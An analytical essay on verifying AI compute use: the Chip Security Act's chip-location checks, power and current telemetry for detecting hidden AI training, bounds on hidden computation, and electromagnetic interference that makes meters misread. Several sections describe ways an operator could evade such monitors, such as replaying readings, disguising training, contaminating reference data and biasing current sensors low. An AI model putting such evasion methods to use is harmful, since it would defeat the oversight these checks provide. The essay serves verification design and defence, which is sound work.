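The Chip Security Act, a US bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require checks of this kind. Representatives from both parties introduced a House version within a week. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June, would add the measure to the annual defense bill. It would give the Commerce Secretary 210 days to report on possible methods and a year to issue a final rule for exported data center chips. The rule would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The options are delay-based verification, periodic on-site audits, regular declarations by a trusted company that controls the chips, and any other method that gives the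 Secretary significant confidence.

The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to the hardware, a kill switch, or a feature that disables chips outside an approved area. The 5G proposal goes well beyond what the amendment requires, because it would need new hardware and would stop chips from running. The Secretary could also waive the amendment's requirements in some cases, including if they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

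In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, which gives a company time to prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the replica servers in the Super Micro case suggest that the danger is real. If the Secretary required only audits, the law could take effect without any chip ever responding to a landmark server.

The Act is close to passing. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip-export bills into the defense bill. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed. Leaders expected to release the final text within days, and it may differ from the June amendment.

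### Nvidia's software and the industry's objections

Nvidia already offers optional software that reports on the state of a customer's chips, and it has confirmed that it is developing a location feature based on signal delays to its own servers. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator installs the reporting program and can switch it off or remove it. Honest companies could use it to prove where their chips are, but a smuggler would not install it.

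The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. The H100 demonstration supports Foster's position that the basic method works, but it is little evidence that the method could be run on every exported chip.

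Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. The higher figure is for 500 servers at $25,000 each.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected to the 2025 bill, warning that attackers could exploit the tracking feature to locate chips in sensitive American systems or even shut them down. It compared the plan to the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in government access, in which a researcher found a major flaw the next year. Supporters answer that a landmark learns only a chip's rough location and nothing about the data on it. The June amendment also weakens the objection because it doesn't require a kill switch. The concern about exploitable flaws remains reasonable, because any new software that answers outside messages gives attackers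 another target.

Critics also fear that foreign customers will distrust American chips with tracking and buy Chinese ones. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Act, argues that tracking could instead increase exports, because officials could safely approve more of them if they could detect smuggling. The amendment also asks the Secretary to recommend looser rules for chips with security mechanisms. Which effect would be larger depends on how buyers react, and there is little evidence about that so far.

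Better engineering can't make a chip's location show who is using it or for what. In *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or training AI for an intermediary with ties to China. The signal delay between the chip and a Singapore landmark would be the same in both cases. They therefore recommend separate checks on who cloud companies' customers are and how much computing power they rent.

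## Power and temperature readings from AI data centers

Signal delay doesn't show whether a chip is being used for AI training or inference. Training adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a model, while inference runs the finished model to answer requests. The difference matters because many proposals for regulating AI set limits on training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, cite a US executive order, in force from October 2023 until January 2025, that required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. They also cite a proposed international agreement that would restrict large training runs but allow inference.

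To enforce such a rule, a verifier has to know what an operator's chips are doing, preferably without seeing the operator's models or data. Power readings are useful because every operation uses energy, and they may also show what kind of work the chips are doing. For the same amount of text, training takes about three times as much computation as inference, because it runs the model forwards, as inference does, and then uses about twice that much computation to calculate how the weights should change.

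*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists power meters among six possible ways to check the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. The others are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data traveling between chips, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The meters would support what the paper calls compute accounting, in which the operator declares its jobs, and the verifier confirms that they ran and checks whether they explain nearly all the computing done. If a facility did 100 units of computing and the declared jobs account for 97, at most three units went to something else.

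### Counters on the chip and meters on the cable

Nvidia's chips already have counters for quantities such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, so nobody has to install any equipment. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of these counters, which software can read once a second without slowing the chip or revealing the model's weights or data.

These readings are vulnerable because the operator controls the software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator could report invented values, or replay readings from a permitted job while running a hidden one. No classifier, however accurate, can make up for this. The problem is smaller when a cloud company monitors its own customers, because the customers control only the programs they run on the company's machines.

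The verifier can own an off-chip sensor, such as a current probe on the chip's supply cable, whose readings do not pass through the operator's hardware or software. The sensor can also take millions of samples a second. However, it measures one quantity instead of nine, and the verifier needs access to the building, probably for as long as the monitoring lasts.

Baker and colleagues list several gaps in off-chip monitoring. A building might have hidden power cables or backup generators that the meters don't cover. An operator might finish a declared job in less chip time while keeping its expected power pattern, then use the remaining time for hidden work. Power readings also can't be converted simply into amounts of computation, because a chip's useful output can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of its maximum. Baker and colleagues suggest inspections, tamper-evident cases, and comparing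 the metered power with the building's cooling equipment and heat output. They still expect that operators could evade both on-chip and off-chip monitoring until research makes substantial progress.

The heat comparison works because nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. Suppose the meters show 10 megawatts, and 240 kilograms of cooling water flows through the building each second. Ten megawatts would warm that much water by 10 °C. If the water comes out 12 °C warmer, the building is using about 12 megawatts, so some of the supply has bypassed the meters. But an outlet temperature sensor that read 2 °C low would hide the difference, and radio interference shifted an incubator's readings by more than that in the experiments described earlier. Nobody appears to have published a similar test on a data center's cooling sensors.

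### Recognizing training on one chip

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other jobs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to large data center chips. A classifier that used the nine counters recognized training with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, the researchers devised 20 families of methods for disguising training and retrained the classifier after each round. It detected every disguise that was represented in its training data. When they withheld one family at a time, its average accuracy was 92.2%. The hardest disguises to detect came from the last round, in which the researchers assumed the operator had a copy of the classifier. When these disguises were withheld, the classifier detected them only 43% to 87% of the time.

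The classifier also mistook about 3% of other work for training, so if 10,000 chips were all running inference, about 300 would look suspicious at any moment. The 43% average detection rate for disguised jobs could mean that every such job triggers the alarm some of the time, in which case each would still stand out over a day. It could also mean that some jobs always trigger the alarm and others never do.

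Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 by clamping a Rogowski coil around its supply cables. A Rogowski coil is a coil of wire that produces a voltage when the current in the cable it surrounds changes. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data.

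They then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, again testing the classifier on each disguise after fitting it only to the other three. It detected at least 99% of the runs for three disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule based on signs of a weight update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an operator who escaped detection would still train more slowly.

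These are strong results for a single probe, but they come from one chip. The probe responds only to changes in current, so it can't measure a steady current or add up the energy a job used, though it can help identify the job.

### Learning only the declared work

Both classifiers need examples of training, and both do worst on disguises that nobody anticipated. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) avoided this by showing a model only the declared work and flagging everything else as suspicious. An alarm then means that the chip did something undeclared, which may or may not be training.

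The experiment recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200, again with a Rogowski coil. The declared work was inference and idle time. The model scored each five-second window by how much it differed from the declared work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows, including windows where the training was disguised in one of five ways. When run continuously for a day, it also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

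The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. It raised none during the 29 minutes of declared inference, but that is too short a period to rule out a true rate of up to six an hour. A verifier could not investigate six alarms an hour from each of several thousand chips. The model tested was also tiny by current standards, and the disguises were not tuned to defeat the monitor.

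This method depends on reference recordings of declared work. They have to come from the operator's own chips, so a dishonest operator could run some training while the verifier is recording. Kimpson used one part of the reference to fit the model of normal work, and the other to set the alarm threshold at the score that only 5% of its windows exceeded. This second part contained 340 windows, so 17 scored above the threshold. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to it, they filled the top 5% by themselves, and the threshold rose to the level of typical training scores. The monitor then missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled declared work.

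Kimpson calls this a silent failure, because the monitor raised no alarms on declared work and seemed to be working. Testing it with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem, since it still flagged more than 99% of such training. An honest mistake can have the same effect. When the first part of the reference left out idle time but the second part included it, the monitor missed all 188 episodes. When both parts left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time, which any verifier would notice.

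Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the reference recording, repeat it on several days, and test the monitor with training that looks as much like the declared work as possible. Signing the probe's samples would not reveal contamination.

### A rhythm in the building's power

A verifier may get only one meter for a whole building, but that meter could still pick up a sign of large training runs. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, usually about once a second. The building's power draw rises and falls in step, a regular pattern that inference doesn't produce.

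In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm with a sonar method that can follow a tone as its pitch drifts. They set it to give a false alarm in 1% of five-minute windows, and it detected at least 96% of windows that contained undisguised training. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over half a second or less. A meter that averages over a full second smooths out a one-second cycle completely, which cut detection to 32% in the tests.

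A 1% false alarm rate means about three false alarms a day, so the team also combined all the windows from a day into one decision, which had a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. The most effective disguise it tried escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs. In small experiments, training with that disguise took 93% more computation to reach the same result, so an operator trying to stay under a limit on computation would have nearly twice as much computation to hide.

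This study used only simulated power data. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but the team devised the inference part itself and had no real recordings to check it against. If real inference were more regular than in the simulation, there would be more false alarms. Other machinery with a one-second cycle would also trigger the detector. A large battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, and some operators may install one anyway to steady their demand on the grid. The verifier would then need a meter between the battery and the chips.

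### How much computation an energy reading can hide

None of these detectors measures how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives a limit, β, on how much hidden computation can go undetected by a perfect energy meter. β is the largest number of hidden operations that the reading can't rule out, divided by the number of operations of the declared type that the machine could do if it ran at full speed for the whole period.

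The meter can't settle the question by itself because the energy per operation varies. It depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, among other things. A given energy total could therefore come from a few expensive operations or many cheap ones. The limit depends on these quantities:

- *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses.
- *r*ₘᵢₙ and *r*ₘₐₓ are the least and most energy that a declared operation could take.
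- *q* is the least energy that a hidden operation could take.
- *e* is the uncertainty about all other energy use, such as idle power and cooling, divided by the machine's capacity.
- *γ* is how many times faster the machine can do hidden operations than declared ones.

Hidden work has to fit within both the unexplained energy and the unused time, so β is the smaller of

(*h*(*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) + *e*)/*q* and (1 − *h*)*γ*

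Suppose a machine can do 100 operations of the declared type in the period, and the operator declares 45. Each takes between 1 and 2 joules, so the verifier has to accept up to 90 joules for the declared work, although it may have used only 45. The other 45 joules could power hidden operations. If the other energy use is uncertain by 10 joules, the total available is 55 joules, enough for 110 hidden operations at half a joule each. The declared work leaves 55% of the time free, which is also enough for 110 hidden operations if they run at twice the speed of the declared ones. β is therefore 1.1, which is above 1 because the hidden operations are of a faster type.

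Measurements on an Nvidia A100, an older data center chip, gave similar ratios. In the worst case, with declared work using 42% of capacity, an energy reading could not rule out hidden operations equal to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that everything favors the operator at once. The team also compared pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one of them with hidden work. The most it hid this way was 0.41 of capacity, so the true worst case on that chip is between 0.41 and 1.16.

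The 1.16 already assumes that the verifier has confirmed that the declared work ran and in which number format. Further knowledge or assumptions lower it:

| What the verifier adds | β |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, measured by running it again on trusted hardware | 0.34 |
| An assumption that hidden work costs as much per operation as a realistic neural network | 0.071 |
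| An assumption that the chip was never cold, which narrows the range of other energy use | 0.059 |

The second row requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed during the original run, and no method of observing it is ready for use. Without the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves β at about 1. The third row replaces the lowest-energy operations the team could measure, which multiplied zeros and computed nothing useful, with operations from two configurations of a real language model. This substitution is reasonable, but some other useful computation could use less energy. The 0.059 figure depends on all of these conditions holding.

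Ten thousand A100s running at full speed would take about a year to do 10²⁶ operations. If the limit for one chip also held for the whole cluster, which the team has not shown, an operator could hide a run of that size in less than 11 months with a β of 1.16, but would need about 17 years with a β of 0.059.

All of these values are based on the assumption that the meter's readings are genuine. Kimpson and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and they took their measurements with the A100's built-in energy counter, in a laboratory where nobody was trying to falsify its readings. The studies of supply current and building power also assume that the operator can't interfere with the sensor.

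A false reading would quickly weaken the limit. Under the tightest conditions, hidden work equal to 1% of capacity uses about 8 watts. If a chip draws 400 watts and its meter reads 30% low, 120 watts go unrecorded. That is enough to hide another 15% of capacity, which raises β from 0.059 to about 0.21.

### Certified meters that misread

Ordinary household electricity meters have made errors much larger than 30%. Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands began investigating after people complained about their bills when electronic meters replaced their old rotating-disc meters. *Runaway energy meters due to conducted electromagnetic interference* (2016) reports laboratory tests in which some meters read more than 250% too high and another read 46% too low. The meters that read high used Rogowski coils, while the one that read low used a Hall sensor, which measures a current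 by its magnetic field.

A larger study the next year tested nine meters made between 2004 and 2014, and five of them read much too high, according to Euronews (2017). The University of Twente put the worst error at 582%, so that meter would have recorded 1 kilowatt-hour as 6.8. IBTimes UK reported that two others read low, by as much as 31%. Frank Leferink, who led the work, estimated that at least 750,000 Dutch households had meters that might be inaccurate. But he told DutchNews (2017) that the tested meters were certified and met every legal requirement. The requirements had not adequately accounted for modern appliances.

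The interference with these meters was unintentional and came from household equipment such as dimmers and energy-saving lamps, which draw current in short, sharp pulses. EMPIR's *Smart meters running backwards* (2021) reports that in one home, metered consumption fell below zero while a television was on, as if the set were generating electricity.

A Rogowski coil's output helps to explain the errors, because its voltage is proportional to how fast the current changes:

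*V* = *M* × (change in current ÷ time taken)

where *M* is a constant of the coil. An ordinary 50-hertz current that peaks at 10 amps changes by at most about 3,100 amps per second. A pulse that rises to 10 amps in 10 microseconds changes by a million amps per second, so the coil's voltage is about 300 times as high. *Susceptibility of static energy meters due to amplifier clipping* (2022) found that such pulses saturate the amplifier after the coil, so the meter calculates the wrong energy.

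Meters that use current transformers are also affected, with errors of up to 200% reported in *Interference on Static Energy Meters Resulting From Droop of the Current Transformer*. Azpúrua, Pous and colleagues exposed 16 meters from across Europe to disturbances recorded at real supply points and found errors as large as several hundred percent.

*Sensitivity of static energy meter reading errors* reports that VSL, the Dutch national measurement institute, reproduced the Twente results on a wider range of meters. *From Susceptible Static Energy Meters to Electromagnetic Compatible Energy Measurements*, a 2023 slide deck by Hartman and van den Brom, lists tests of more than 70 meters, Dutch rules that require new meters to work correctly with all the test signals, and work on adding such signals to a European standard.

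*Improving Static Energy Meter Robustness Against Conducted EMI* (2024) describes a simple repair, a filter between the coil and the amplifier, that reduced errors from 1,632% to below 2.5%. Manufacturers could have included the filter from the start, but the certification tests gave them no reason to.

### Interference aimed at current sensors

A few researchers have deliberately made current sensors misread. In *Assault and Battery*, Szakály, Köhler and colleagues (2023) transmitted radio signals of less than a tenth of a watt from close by at four commercial sensors sold for uses such as electric vehicle charging and solar power. One sensor read low by a constant amount whatever the true current was. Another read high, a third could be made to read either high or low, and the fourth's reading did not change. The third has its converter on the same chip as the sensor, so this design does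 not guarantee protection against radio interference.

Current sensors are attractive targets because they often produce very small voltages. One common method is to pass the current through a small resistor and measure the voltage across it. A higher resistance would give a stronger signal but waste more power as heat. Szakály and colleagues note that at 1,000 amps, designers may have to keep the signal to about 1 millivolt. Interference that shifted the signal by 0.1 millivolts would then change the reading by 100 amps, or 10%.

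*Electromagnetic Sensor and Actuator Attacks on Power Converters for Electric Vehicles* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which interference raised a reading from 1.05 to 1.36 amps while the true current stayed at 1 amp. The researchers placed their source directly on the circuit board, which an outsider could rarely do. *ReThink* (2024) examines Hall sensors in power inverters. In theory, interference with the Hall element can only raise the reading, but interference with the amplifier can shift it either way.

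An operator hiding computation needs the sensor to read too low, so the constant downward shift in one of the commercial sensors is the most relevant of these results. It is also one of the hardest to notice, because the reading still rises and falls by the right amounts.

### What carries over to a data center

Data center meters share the underlying weaknesses of household meters, because they also use coils, resistors or magnetic sensors, followed by amplifiers and converters. The appliances in Dutch homes caused interference by accident, but a data center operator could cause it deliberately. The exact errors found in household meters do not apply to data center meters, though, because household meters are designed for a smooth 50-hertz current, whereas the probes on the H200 measured rapid fluctuations in a direct current and could follow much faster changes. Pulses that overload a household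 meter might be well within the probes' range.

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to falsify the reading of a current probe on an AI chip or of a data center's power meter. It is also unclear whether a data center's own power electronics could accidentally cause errors like those in Dutch homes. A laboratory that already has an instrumented server could easily test both possibilities.

The risk probably differs between the methods. A constant downward shift in the readings would increase the amount of computation that could be hidden from a check on total energy. It would have little effect on Kimpson's monitor or Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, which look at patterns and ignore the signal's overall strength. To hide training from them, the interference would have to cancel or imitate rapid changes in the current. A clumsy attempt would add noise unlike any declared work, which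 would probably set off Kimpson's monitor.

The existing equipment was not built to resist interference. Kimpson's recorder took about 200,000 samples a second with no filter in front of the converter, so signals too fast for that rate could enter the data through aliasing. During training, these signals added at most 0.32% to the measured variation, but when the chip was idle they could have been up to 13 times as large as the genuine signal. The monitor may therefore have learned to recognize an idle chip partly from aliased noise.

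A filter would prevent aliasing, but it can also remove useful information. In the simulated study of building power, a meter taking two readings a second could detect some of the faster training rhythms only because of aliasing. With a sharp filter, it would need about 3.4 readings a second to detect them.

A verifier could also measure the same cable with two types of sensor. In the 2016 household tests, the Rogowski coils read high and the Hall sensor read low, so a pair with one of each would have disagreed widely. The operator should not choose the supplier of either sensor, because a hidden Trojan can pass routine tests. Sealed cases would prevent the operator from tampering with the wiring by hand, but they would not block radio waves or pulses in the cable itself.

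### What a signature adds

Signing makes the most difference for on-chip counters, because the easiest fraud against them is to report invented numbers. Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements. The monitoring program has to read the counters through a path that the operator can't alter. A hardware-protected key has to sign the readings together with a fresh random number. The chip has to attest that it is running the approved monitoring program, since an operator could otherwise substitute one that labels every workload as inference. In late 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the protected paths and attested monitoring software did not yet exist.

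With all three in place, an operator could no longer change the readings in software, but could still use interference to change the voltage from the power sensor. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rates would therefore apply only to an operator who did not interfere with the sensors.

Signing is less useful for an off-chip meter, since the verifier already owns the meter. The signature mainly protects readings while they travel over the operator's network or are stored in the operator's building. This lets the verifier collect them remotely, although some facility owners may refuse, fearing that the data would reveal secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest following the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can read instrument logs on site under the owner's supervision. Signing is useful there too, because the logs may be stored for months between visits.

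Signing also helps settle disputes, but not if only the verifier controls the key. A government accused of hidden training could then claim that the verifier had invented the readings, and the signature would not refute this. Linked signatures from both sides, like those designed for the treaty seismometers, would stop either side from denying what the meter had recorded. They could still argue about whether the meter was accurate and whether every cable into the building had one.
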